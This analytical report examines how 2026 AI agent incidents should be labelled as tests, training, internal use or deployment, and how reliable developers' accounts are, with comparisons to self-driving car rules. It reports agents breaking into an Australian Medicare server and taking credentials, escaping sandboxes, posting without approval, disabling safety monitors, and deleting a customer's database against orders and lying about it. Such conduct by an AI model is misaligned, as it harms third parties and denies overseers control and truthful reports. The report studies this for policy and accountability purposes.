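Irregular and AISI were at least clearly running tests, but in other incidents of 2026, an AI agent went wrong while a developer was training it or while the developer's staff were using it for their work. Neither "test" nor "released product" describes these cases well. The labels can also mislead when one of them does apply. In 2025, for example, the press wrote about an "experiment" when a product on general sale had lost a customer's data.

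### The Medicare case

In June 2026 OpenAI asked a model to research how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's later statement to Australia, which describes the model as experimental, internal-only and not intended for release. The model also lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

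The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government e-mails and text messages. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it turned to the statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent discovered that the server would carry out instructions sent through the portal's public page without requiring a password. It read internal files and settings, and saved a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

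OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare break-in until August. After the Hugging Face attack, it searched its earlier training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses to collect tips about security flaws from the public. Staff didn't see the email until the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the break-in public on 23 September.

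The e-mail said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime. The difference matters to Services Australia because an intruder can use a stolen credential to get back in after engineers have fixed the original flaw.

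OpenAI published that statement, an apology called *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September. The apology named four Australian bodies whose systems OpenAI's models had accessed. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the date OpenAI told each of them. OpenAI later added a fifth, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*.

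| Australian body | What OpenAI's models did | When OpenAI told it |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands on the Medicare statistics server and took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to download settings and survey totals | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Used credentials built into a public crime map to retrieve settings and logs | 18 September |
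| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics that were apparently public; tried to get past access controls and failed | 24 September |
| New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service | Used specially written queries to work out hidden details of a fire-history database | After the first four |

These cases differ a lot in seriousness. The Medicare agent broke into a server. The crime map already sends its credentials to visitors' browsers, and the model used them to retrieve logs that the bureau almost certainly did not mean to publish. In the Victorian case, OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible.

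Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had delayed contacting anyone because it wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He now thinks it is better to inform victims even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's e-mail.

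At the time of the hearing, OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for similar incidents. The search used OpenAI's own AI models, running on about 7,000 dedicated processors, and cost more than $500,000 a day. It goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Kwon said it had found no further Australian cases, but five is a minimum count for Australia because much of the data had not yet been searched.

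### What does "training and evaluation" mean on a live website?

OpenAI's description of the Medicare run changed within a week. When the news broke, the company said the activity was part of an internal evaluation, according to Reporter.gr's *Νέο καμπανάκι για την ΤΝ*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* said it wasn't clear whether the hack had occurred during testing. In its apology, OpenAI wrote "internal training and evaluation". The Straits Times' report of the October hearing again uses "evaluation", while Stanciuc writes that the models accessed the websites during training.

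The apology suggests that training was at least part of the purpose. In it, OpenAI says that it gives its models research questions on many subjects, and that this "trains a model to find, interpret and analyse publicly available information". But OpenAI uses such questions for both purposes, so the explanation doesn't settle which one applied to this run. That depends on whether OpenAI used the result to update the model's weights.

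That fact affects what OpenAI has to repair. Suppose an agent breaks into a server, finds the figure for skin medicines, and gets full marks because the grading software checks only whether the number is right. In an evaluation, the score is too high, and the developer can delete it. In training, the break-in is rewarded, so the model becomes slightly more likely to try one the next time a website denies it access, and other models built from the same weights may inherit the tendency. While investigating the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had already found a training task in which an agent was rewarded for breaking in and copying the answer.

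Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the Medicare agent didn't have to escape from anything. In June, OpenAI had given the model access to the live web to look things up for its task. Only the model's training and whatever safeguards remained could keep it out of badly protected websites. Saying that the incident "happened in a test" could therefore mislead readers into thinking the model was meant to be sealed off from the internet.

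OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives the models saved copies of web pages instead. An agent can attack a saved copy without touching the agency's server. But a saved page can't answer a new query, so models will get less practice with search forms and interactive maps, which provide access to much public data. A developer that wants its agents to use such sites well will therefore have a reason to reopen the connection.

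The Medicare case is in one respect better evidence about products than the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody had asked the model to hack anything. OpenAI says its research questions resemble the detailed questions that users might ask, and a health journalist could easily ask ChatGPT this one. The case therefore shows that a model can start hacking during ordinary work, but not that ChatGPT would, because this model was not the one on sale and lacked some of the product's safeguards.

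It also does not show how often this happens. According to tabled documents reported by Information Age, OpenAI told Services Australia's staff and others that its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

About 100 organisations in even one billion runs is about one for every 10 million runs. But many of those runs may have had no web access, agents may have attacked the same organisation more than once, and the search was not finished.

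The training run of 20 September is easier to classify. A model that was supposed to have no internet access got online and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training for its most capable models and decided not to resume training this one, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI scraps debut of AI model as it sets new guardrails*. With no reported victim, this was probably a hazard rather than an incident in the OECD's terms.

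Calling the incident a test would make it hard to understand why OpenAI abandoned the model. The risk that the model had learned something bad in training would be a sensible reason, though OpenAI may have had others.

### When the developer's own staff are the users

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. According to Futurism, which drew on reports by The Information and The Verge, the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was partly wrong, and another employee acted on it. For almost two hours, engineers could see large amounts of company and user data that they had no permission to view. Meta rated the incident "SEV1", its second-highest severity level for security incidents.

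The incident happened during internal use. The engineer wanted an answer to a real question, nobody was testing or training the agent, and no customer was using it. The incident could still have harmed people outside Meta, because some of the exposed data belonged to Meta's users. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data.

Meta also said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the employee who followed the advice should have checked it. It's reasonable to expect the employee to check, since a notice on the forum made clear that the answer came from a bot. But Meta's description of what the agent did leaves out that posting the answer was itself an action, and that the engineer hadn't approved it. The case also complicates the question of which real systems an agent can reach, because this agent couldn't change who had access to the data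 but could persuade someone who could.

Internal use can disrupt customers more directly. Futurism also reports that Amazon's in-house coding tool made faulty changes that caused at least two outages in 2025 at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. Customers who depended on those services may never have used the tool.

Incidents that fit neither label can also involve released models. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents running on publicly available models had interfered with its safety monitoring during internal coding work (Engadget, *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*). These agents fit neither "pre-deployment" nor "post-deployment", like Alder 2 on the Tuesday when an engineer used it for billing code.

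A case from July 2026 is closer to a test. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that OpenAI paused staff access to a model built to work for long periods, after it took actions that users had not authorised. Staff had used the model for real work, including mathematics that OpenAI says led to the disproof of a well-known conjecture. But the rollout was also limited and monitored, and during it OpenAI saw behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. The company used what it saw to create new tests before giving some staff access again.

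### An "experiment" with a product on sale

The Replit case, by contrast, sounded like a test but involved a product. Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software for its customers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent 12 days trying to build a program with it. According to Storyboard18's *Replit CEO apologises after AI tool deletes company data, fakes 4,000 profiles* (2025), he had told the agent to stop changing the code. The agent deleted his production database, the live one rather than a practice copy, and invented thousands of user profiles. Lemkin also complained that it lied about what it had done.

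Storyboard18 calls this an "investor-led experiment", which fairly describes what Lemkin was doing, since he wanted to see how far he could get with the tool. But he was experimenting as a customer, and the tool was still a product rather than a prototype. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and offered him a refund, which companies don't normally offer to test subjects.

Replit's fixes are also consistent with a product failure. Masad promised to separate customers' live databases from their development copies automatically, and to add a mode for discussing plans with the agent without changing code. Both changes protect other customers, who could have lost data in the same way without running an experiment.

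The table applies the five questions to the main cases.

| Case | Which model? | Configuration | Who ran it? | Purpose | Real systems in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, June 2026 | An unreleased research model | Some safeguards missing; live web access | OpenAI | Training, evaluation or both | Public websites |
| Training run, 20 September 2026 | A model still in training | Supposed to have no internet access | OpenAI | Training | An outside chatbot, once the model got online |
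| Meta, March 2026 | The model behind an in-house agent | Able to post on an internal forum | A Meta engineer | To answer a technical question | The forum and, through a colleague, access to user data |
| OpenAI's coding agents, October 2026 | Models already available to the public | Set up for internal coding work | OpenAI's staff | To write software | OpenAI's own code and monitoring |
| Replit, July 2025 | The model behind Replit's agent | The product on sale | A customer | To build a program | The customer's live database |

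The Replit case is the only one in which someone outside the developer ran the agent. If a database used that criterion to label incidents "deployed" or "not deployed", it would group the other four together, although two happened during ordinary office work and two during model development. If it used whether the model was on sale, OpenAI's coding agents would be grouped with Replit's.

### The case for a third category

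Adding "internal use" as a third category would cover the Meta case and OpenAI's coding agents. It would also draw attention to risks that tests and customer complaints are unlikely to reveal. Charnock and colleagues point out that a faulty model working inside a developer could put weaknesses into the company's code or corrupt the next model's training data. They want developers to disclose two things that customers cannot observe: how long models used internally work without a human steering them, and what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviews.

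The protections also differ. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants its models to be safe both in-house and with users, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships. If the bar for internal models is lower, readers can infer little about the filters customers rely on from an incident among staff, or about the agents staff use from a product's good record. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses that testing the public product might not have revealed.

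Their definition is a little too narrow for sorting incidents because it depends on whether a model's work shapes the developer's research or infrastructure. An agent that answers a technical question on a forum might not qualify, and one that handles staff expenses almost certainly wouldn't, even if it exposed everyone's bank details. Counting all real work that a developer's staff do with a model avoids this problem.

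The main objection to adding categories is that a developer could pick the most flattering one. Suppose that on Tuesday, the engineer using Alder 2 to write billing software lets the agent overwrite the furniture retailer's invoices. The developer could accurately call this an internal-use incident, but most people would then assume the problem stayed inside the company. OpenAI could likewise describe its July rollout as internal use or as a monitored trial, depending on which sounded better.

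A third category could tempt developers to obscure what happened, but having only two doesn't remove that temptation. OpenAI described the Medicare run first as evaluation and then as training and evaluation, even without a third category. With only two, a developer can also label staff use "testing", which makes it sound more controlled than it was.

A fixed rule would leave less room for choice of label. An incident could count as internal use whenever someone at the developer meant to rely on the agent's work, even if colleagues were also studying the agent. OpenAI's July rollout would count under that rule because staff wanted the mathematics. The Medicare run would not, because OpenAI presumably didn't need data on Victoria's spending on skin creams. Developers could publish their answers to the five questions, and a regulator or database editor could assign the category.

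It would also help to apply the same reporting rules to every category. A developer would then gain no legal advantage by attributing a break-in to a test, a training run or an engineer's use of the model. One label might still look better to the public than another, so the answers to the five questions need to be public too.

A third category for internal use would not cover the Medicare case or the run of 20 September, because neither was internal use. Classifying them requires distinguishing training from evaluation. OpenAI made that distinction when it discussed its agents' posts on the German-language wiki. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company as saying that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment "during training, evaluation, and deployment". OpenAI did not list internal use separately, though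 it may count it as deployment. Four categories (training, evaluation, internal use and external deployment) would cover all the cases in the table, and an incident could belong to more than one.

Incidents can also be classified by what the agent did. On 16 October 2026 three US agencies, including NIST, published voluntary practices for managing what they call control incidents. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* summarises their definition as an agent taking significant actions, without instruction, that compromise the rules or controls its operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The definition applies even if the developer calls the run a test. The Medicare break-in fits, because OpenAI had meant the model to use published statistics. So does the Replit incident, in which the company's agent ignored a customer's order to stop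 changing the code.

The definition doesn't cover incidents in which the agent does what its operator asks, such as the espionage campaign that used Claude in 2025. The agencies also wrote their practices to cover training and evaluation, so a company that had an incident like Meta's or Replit's could reasonably conclude that the document wasn't meant for it.

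## How much is a developer's own account worth as evidence?

A developer's account of an incident deserves the most trust when it damages the developer and outsiders could expose a lie. It deserves much less when it reassures customers and only the developer holds the records. In 2026, developers corrected or added to several of their accounts, and those changes give some idea of how such accounts go wrong.

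### False, incomplete or mistaken

Suppose Alder 3 breaks into the haulage company's server, and its developer announces that this happened during a test. The announcement could be false. Perhaps an engineer was using Alder 3 to write billing code, and the press office said "test" because it sounded better. The announcement could also be true but leave out something important, such as an earlier escape that staff noticed and ignored. Or the developer could be mistaken. Its records might list the run as an evaluation, although an automatic process also fed the scores into the model's next round of training.

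The best-supported criticism of developers' accounts is that they leave things out. OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face described a highly isolated environment but omitted that agents had taken over part of it weeks earlier. Anthropic's July post did not mention that Claude Opus 4.7 had deleted a company's records. OpenAI's statement about its models' break-in during Irregular's test gave neither a date nor a model name. Readers can find these gaps by comparing an early statement with a later one, or with the five questions, without guessing what staff were thinking.

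Mistakes are nearly as well documented, because developers have admitted several. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January, and the company later withdrew part of its explanation for the other three. A company also can't accurately describe what it didn't monitor, and KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

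A mistake can also become a misleading statement if the developer learns the truth and doesn't correct it. OpenAI first told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that its model accessed credentials, and later admitted that the model had taken some. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI's staff learned this, so they can't tell how long the company took to correct the error after discovering it.

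There is less evidence of developers lying than of them making mistakes or leaving things out. None of the published investigations into the 2026 incidents found that a developer had knowingly given a false origin for one. That is only mildly reassuring, because readers can't tell a successful lie from a true statement. Companies sometimes correct mistakes and fill in omissions, but they hardly ever admit to lying, so the public record would contain few known lies even if developers told many.

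### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group, on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and withholding information from investigators.

According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI had reason to know its assurances were wrong if staff ignored the signs, but it may have believed them if staff missed the signs.

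OpenAI admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80 losses of control, while the complaint says it had publicly reported 27, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The allegation about withheld information rests mainly on this gap. The state also says that OpenAI responded to a subpoena with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents.

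The complaint's figure of 80 counts losses of control, which need not be attacks. For example, an agent that gets onto the internet against orders and does nothing there is out of control but hasn't attacked anyone. Bonta's office also spoke of "at least 80 cyber incidents", which is easy to misread as 80 attacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the count is OpenAI's own and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

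OpenAI had also indicated the scale publicly by saying that more than 100 organisations had been notified. That number can't be compared directly with 27 or 80, because one runaway agent can affect several organisations. Most of the cases have not been described publicly. Inc. Russia reports the state's claim that some of them exposed employees' personal data.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also cites the company's technical report, its stronger safeguards and the independent report as signs of an "extensive and transparent effort" in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In the statements quoted by the Associated Press and CBS News, OpenAI neither disputes the figure of 80 nor explains the gap. Other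 labs may well have the same problem, but that has no bearing on whether OpenAI fully described its own incidents.

No court has ruled on any of this, and the state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims it has yet to prove. The complaint is also incomplete. It says that, according to OpenAI, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its fuller account, OpenAI says that Hugging Face's announcement came first, but that OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents after an alert on its own systems.

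### What does a developer gain by saying "it was a test"?

A developer that says "it was a test" tells customers that the version they use is different and probably safer, and suggests that somebody was in charge and taking measurements. But the developer also admits that it ran a dangerous agent on purpose and failed to contain it. California bases its case on that admission, blaming the attack on OpenAI's "decision to test models it knew to be dangerous".

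Whether a developer would be tempted to falsely call the incident a test depends on what really happened. If a customer had told Alder 3 to rob the haulage company, the developer would do better to blame the customer. If Alder 3 had gone wrong while a paying customer was using it to plan deliveries, calling the incident a test would be a very useful lie, because the truth would worry every other customer. If an employee had been using it for office work, calling that a test would make the work sound more controlled than it was.

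An admission against interest deserves extra weight because people seldom invent facts that hurt them. American courts use this reasoning when deciding whether to admit an absent witness's out-of-court statements. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had found cocaine in Reginald Harris's car. He confessed and said the drugs belonged to Fredel Williamson, but then refused to testify. The Supreme Court held that the exception for statements against interest covers only the parts that incriminate the speaker, because mixing damaging truths with falsehoods is an effective way to lie. Harris's admission that he carried the drugs didn't make his claim about Williamson more reliable.

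The same goes for OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. The statement that its agents broke in hurts OpenAI, and both the victim and METR found evidence for it. The statement that it had switched off filters makes the company look careless but also gives customers a reason not to worry. The claim that the product's safeguards would have caught the attack only helps OpenAI, and no outsider has confirmed it. A reader may believe the first statement because it hurts OpenAI, but that reason doesn't apply to the claim about safeguards.

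Some admissions also harm a developer less than they appear to. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now get around technical controls. A company that sells capable agents loses less by saying this than a bank would by admitting that its vault didn't lock, because the admission also suggests that the company's product is capable. The statement may be true, but it shouldn't fully count as an admission against the company's own interest.

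An admission is worth more as evidence if the developer could still have kept the incident quiet. Hugging Face's investigation turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI might not have been able to deny involvement for long. Google confirmed its model's break-ins only after the press had reported them. Anthropic deserves more credit for disclosing its first three incidents, because the two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. But OpenAI's disclosure nine days earlier had probably made it riskier for any developer to keep quiet.

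### How the chance of being caught changes the answer

A developer's claim that "it was a test" is stronger evidence the less often the developer would say it if it weren't true. The figures in this example are invented. Before the developer of Alder 3 comments, a reporter thinks there is a 60% chance that the incident was a test and a 40% chance that it came from a product or staff use. If it was a test, the developer will say so 90% of the time and otherwise say nothing.

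If the incident didn't come from a test, the developer weighs what it would gain by lying against the $100 million it would lose if caught. The gain comes mostly from sales it would otherwise lose, and it varies by incident. The reporter can't see the gain, so she treats every amount from zero to $100 million as equally likely. The developer has a 50% chance of getting caught, so a lie costs it $50 million on average. It therefore lies only when the gain is above $50 million, which under the reporter's assumption is half the time.

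The chance that the incident really was a test, once the developer has said so, is then:

0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.54 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 73%

| Chance of getting caught | How often the developer says "test" when it wasn't one | Chance that it was a test, given the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 10% | 93% |

In the top row, the developer's statement is worthless as evidence. The developer would say "test" 90% of the time whether or not it was true, so the reporter's estimate of the chance that it was a test stays at 60%. The penalty for getting caught also matters. If it were only $50 million, the developer in the middle row would lie 75% of the time, and the reporter's estimate would drop from 73% to 64%.

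Fear of getting caught doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Suppose a developer that means to tell the truth about a product failure mistakes it for a test 5% of the time. In the bottom row, the developer would then say "test" for 14.5% of product failures rather than 10%, and the probability that an incident it calls a test really was one would fall from 93% to 90%. Even if every lie were certain to be exposed, that probability would not rise above 96%.

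The calculation also gives only the probability that the label is true. A reporter who is 93% sure that Alder 3 was being tested still doesn't know whether an almost identical model is on sale, or whether staff had seen Alder 3 escape before.

A developer's chance of being caught making a false claim varies from one claim to the next, even within a single press release. If OpenAI had lied about its agents working on a hacking benchmark, Hugging Face could have used its logs to expose the lie. But if OpenAI gave the wrong answer about whether the Medicare run was for training or evaluation, outsiders could find out only from the company's own records and staff.

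### Who finds out about AI incidents?

Public incident records don't show how often outsiders catch what companies miss or hide, because they leave out problems that companies find and never disclose. Mumtaz and colleagues found that companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of 480 recorded incidents, but that doesn't mean outsiders catch 95% of all incidents. If companies had found another 1,000 problems and disclosed none of them, the database would still show 24 of 480, although the companies would have detected 1,024 of 1,480, or 69%.

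The study also concerns systems in use, which customers and journalists can watch. A test has no customers, and its victims may not notice that anything happened. Services Australia did not know about the Medicare break-in until OpenAI told it 84 days later.

Another of the study's findings is weaker than it looks. Among the incidents that companies detected themselves, 87.5% showed at least partial signs of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders found. But Mumtaz and colleagues counted how an incident was detected as one of the signs of monitoring, so a large gap was almost inevitable. The 87.5% is also only 21 of 24 incidents, and the companies involved may be better run in other ways.

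The study does support the claim that when an AI failure becomes public, an outsider has usually revealed it. A developer therefore takes a real risk if it lies about a failure in a popular product, but a smaller one if it lies about a run on its own servers.

### What a false account can cost

California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, and they face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of either rule. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

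A developer that falsely says an incident was a test might not break SB 53, because the origin of a $2 million break-in may have little to do with catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Falsely saying that a sandbox was sealed would be more likely to break the law, provided the model inside posed such a risk. The law is also hard to enforce because, as Kwon and Casper note, developers send the state summaries of the risks from internal use without the underlying data, and the law sets up no independent way to verify those summaries.

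Consumer law is broader. California's Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta is using against OpenAI, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, only that its statements were likely to. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be just $400,000. Courts can count violations differently, though, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change how it tests its models, which could cost far more.

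Federal securities law forbids materially false statements in connection with buying or selling shares, including shares in private companies. It also forbids half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out. But in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the rule against half-truths doesn't cover pure silence. So a developer could be liable if it tells investors its sandbox is secure while knowing that agents have escaped from it, but probably not if it says nothing about the sandbox, unless another rule requires it to speak.

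These penalties deter a developer only if it might get caught, and employees are often the most likely to expose it. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain dangers or violations. Kwon and Casper point out that these staff must still recognise the problem and accept a risk to their careers, and that New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. California's suit also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS, but the suit's claims are unproven.

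A false account is more likely to be exposed when more people know the truth. Suppose each of them has an independent 2% chance of speaking out. The chance that at least one does is 45% if 30 people know, but 6% if three know. Dozens of engineers may know which server an agent attacked, while only a few executives may know whether the company planned to sell the model.

Documents can also expose a lie years later, if they survive. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* describes a letter in which state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. Forkast reports that the letter, dated 3 August, covers pre-release models, safety policies and testing procedures, and warns that OpenAI could face sanctions if it fails to keep these records. The demand makes a false statement riskier, because lawyers may later compare the statement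 with what staff wrote at the time, but it doesn't give the public access to the records.

### Does punishing candour make developers say less?

California's complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and the figure of 80 also came from OpenAI. Other developers might conclude that saying less is safer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer finds a break-in that the victim hasn't noticed. Reporting it would cost the developer $5 million in lawsuits and lost sales. Keeping quiet would carry a 10% chance that the truth comes out and costs it $30 million, which is $3 million on average. A developer that cared only about money would keep quiet, and the victim would go on using a stolen password.

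But if a confession cancelled all penalties, a developer could keep testing in a leaky sandbox, apologise after each break-in and leave the victims to pay for repairs. Lawmakers can make reporting cheaper than concealment without cancelling every penalty. In the example, they could raise the cost of concealment above $50 million or cut the cost of prompt reporting below $3 million. American aviation regulators lower the cost of reporting. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

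California's suit accuses OpenAI of careless testing, misleading assurances and withholding information under subpoena. A developer could avoid the subpoena charge by disclosing more. Still, OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit, because it has published far more about its incidents than Google has about its own, and the suit doesn't name Google. OpenAI's known incidents are also more numerous and more serious, which may be reason enough to sue it first. But if states mostly pursue the developers that publish the most, the others will have a good reason to publish less. It's too early to tell whether the suit has had that effect.

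### Which claims could outsiders expose?

The table ranks common claims by how easily someone outside the developer could expose them if they were false, starting with the easiest.

| Claim | Who could expose it | What makes that difficult |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent accessed this server but took no customer data" | The server's owner, from its logs | The logs may be incomplete |
| "The agent was working on a benchmark" | A contractor, or a victim whose logs contain benchmark answers | Customers run benchmarks too, and developers train on similar tasks |
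| "Our product's filters would have stopped it" | Researchers who try the same task on the product | The developer may have improved the filters since, or may forbid the attempt |
| "The model was not on sale" | An investigator with the developer's records of each run | A released model and an unreleased one leave the same traces on a victim's server |
| "We did not train on the results" | Staff, or an investigator with the training records | Nothing outside the company would look different |
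| "We never intended to release the model" | Staff, or an investigator with plans from before the incident | Few people may know, and plans change |
| "We found no other cases" | Staff who know of one that the company had already found | Another case may show only that the search missed it |

A claim near the bottom of the ranking may still be true, but it is weak evidence because the developer would risk little by making it falsely.

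If OpenAI later sold the research model that attacked Hugging Face, the claim that it was "never intended for release" would look false, but the company could say it had changed its mind. Documents from before July would be much better evidence, because their writers didn't know there would be an attack to explain.

"We found no other cases" comes last because it can be true no matter how many cases there are. Anthropic could truthfully have said it in July, before it found the January incident. The claim is stronger evidence when the developer says how many records it searched and how, because a company that barely looked could make it too.

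## How have regulators checked such accounts for self-driving cars?

Regulators have been distinguishing testing from deployment for longer with self-driving cars than with any other AI product. U.S. regulators have also investigated a test vehicle that killed a pedestrian and punished a robotaxi company that left the worst part of a crash out of its report.

### Permits depend on the label, and crash reports mostly don't

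A company needs permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run self-driving cars in the state. It must test the cars first with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel ready to take over, and then without one before it can apply to deploy them commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted in April 2026, which require 50,000 miles at each test stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The new rules do not change the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

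The permit a company needs depends on how its cars are labeled, so companies have a reason to dispute the label. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit. It argued that a car with a person watching at the wheel wasn't autonomous under California law. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona.

The label also used to affect which crashes companies had to report to the DMV. Under the earlier rules, a company had to report a collision within 10 days if the car was driving under a testing permit, but not under a deployment permit. A company could therefore report less to the DMV once it had paying passengers. The 2026 rules expand collision reporting and require data on miles travelled.

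The federal rules avoid most of this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, first ordered companies to report crashes in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads if the automated driving system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The order includes prototypes, with or without a safety driver, so Uber's 2016 argument would fail.

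A company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle needs towing. Most crashes that cause only minor damage must be reported by the next month. A company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

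The order's reporting rules do depend on a different label, driver assistance. A system gets that label if it steers and brakes but the human must keep watching the road, and the company then doesn't have to report tow-aways or minor crashes. A prototype's label depends on what the company intends the finished system to do. Intentions are hard to check, as with OpenAI's claim that it never meant to release its research model, but a company raising money to build driverless taxis would struggle to deny that it intends to build them.

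The five days begin when the company hears of a crash from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. It must send the information it has and update the report later. Under a rule like this, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare break-in to a regulator by 17 August 2026, more than three weeks before it told Services Australia.

NHTSA doesn't verify companies' crash reports before accepting them. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it kept its crash-reporting order unchanged, said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation, and rejected requests for independent verification. It argued that verification would delay the reports and make them more expensive. It compares the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, and investigates some crashes itself. Relying on these checks is reasonable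 for serious crashes, because the police usually write their own report when someone is hurt, but less so for minor ones. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports complains that the 2025 version of the order does little about companies that underreport.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. It was following a set test route with an Uber operator at the wheel, so this was plainly a test, although Herzberg had never agreed to take part.

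In its first public statement, Uber offered condolences and promised to cooperate, but did not explain the crash. The company told federal investigators that its system relied on an attentive operator to step in when it failed. That was true, but the operator was streaming a television show on her phone instead of paying attention. If the investigation had stopped there, the public might have blamed her alone.

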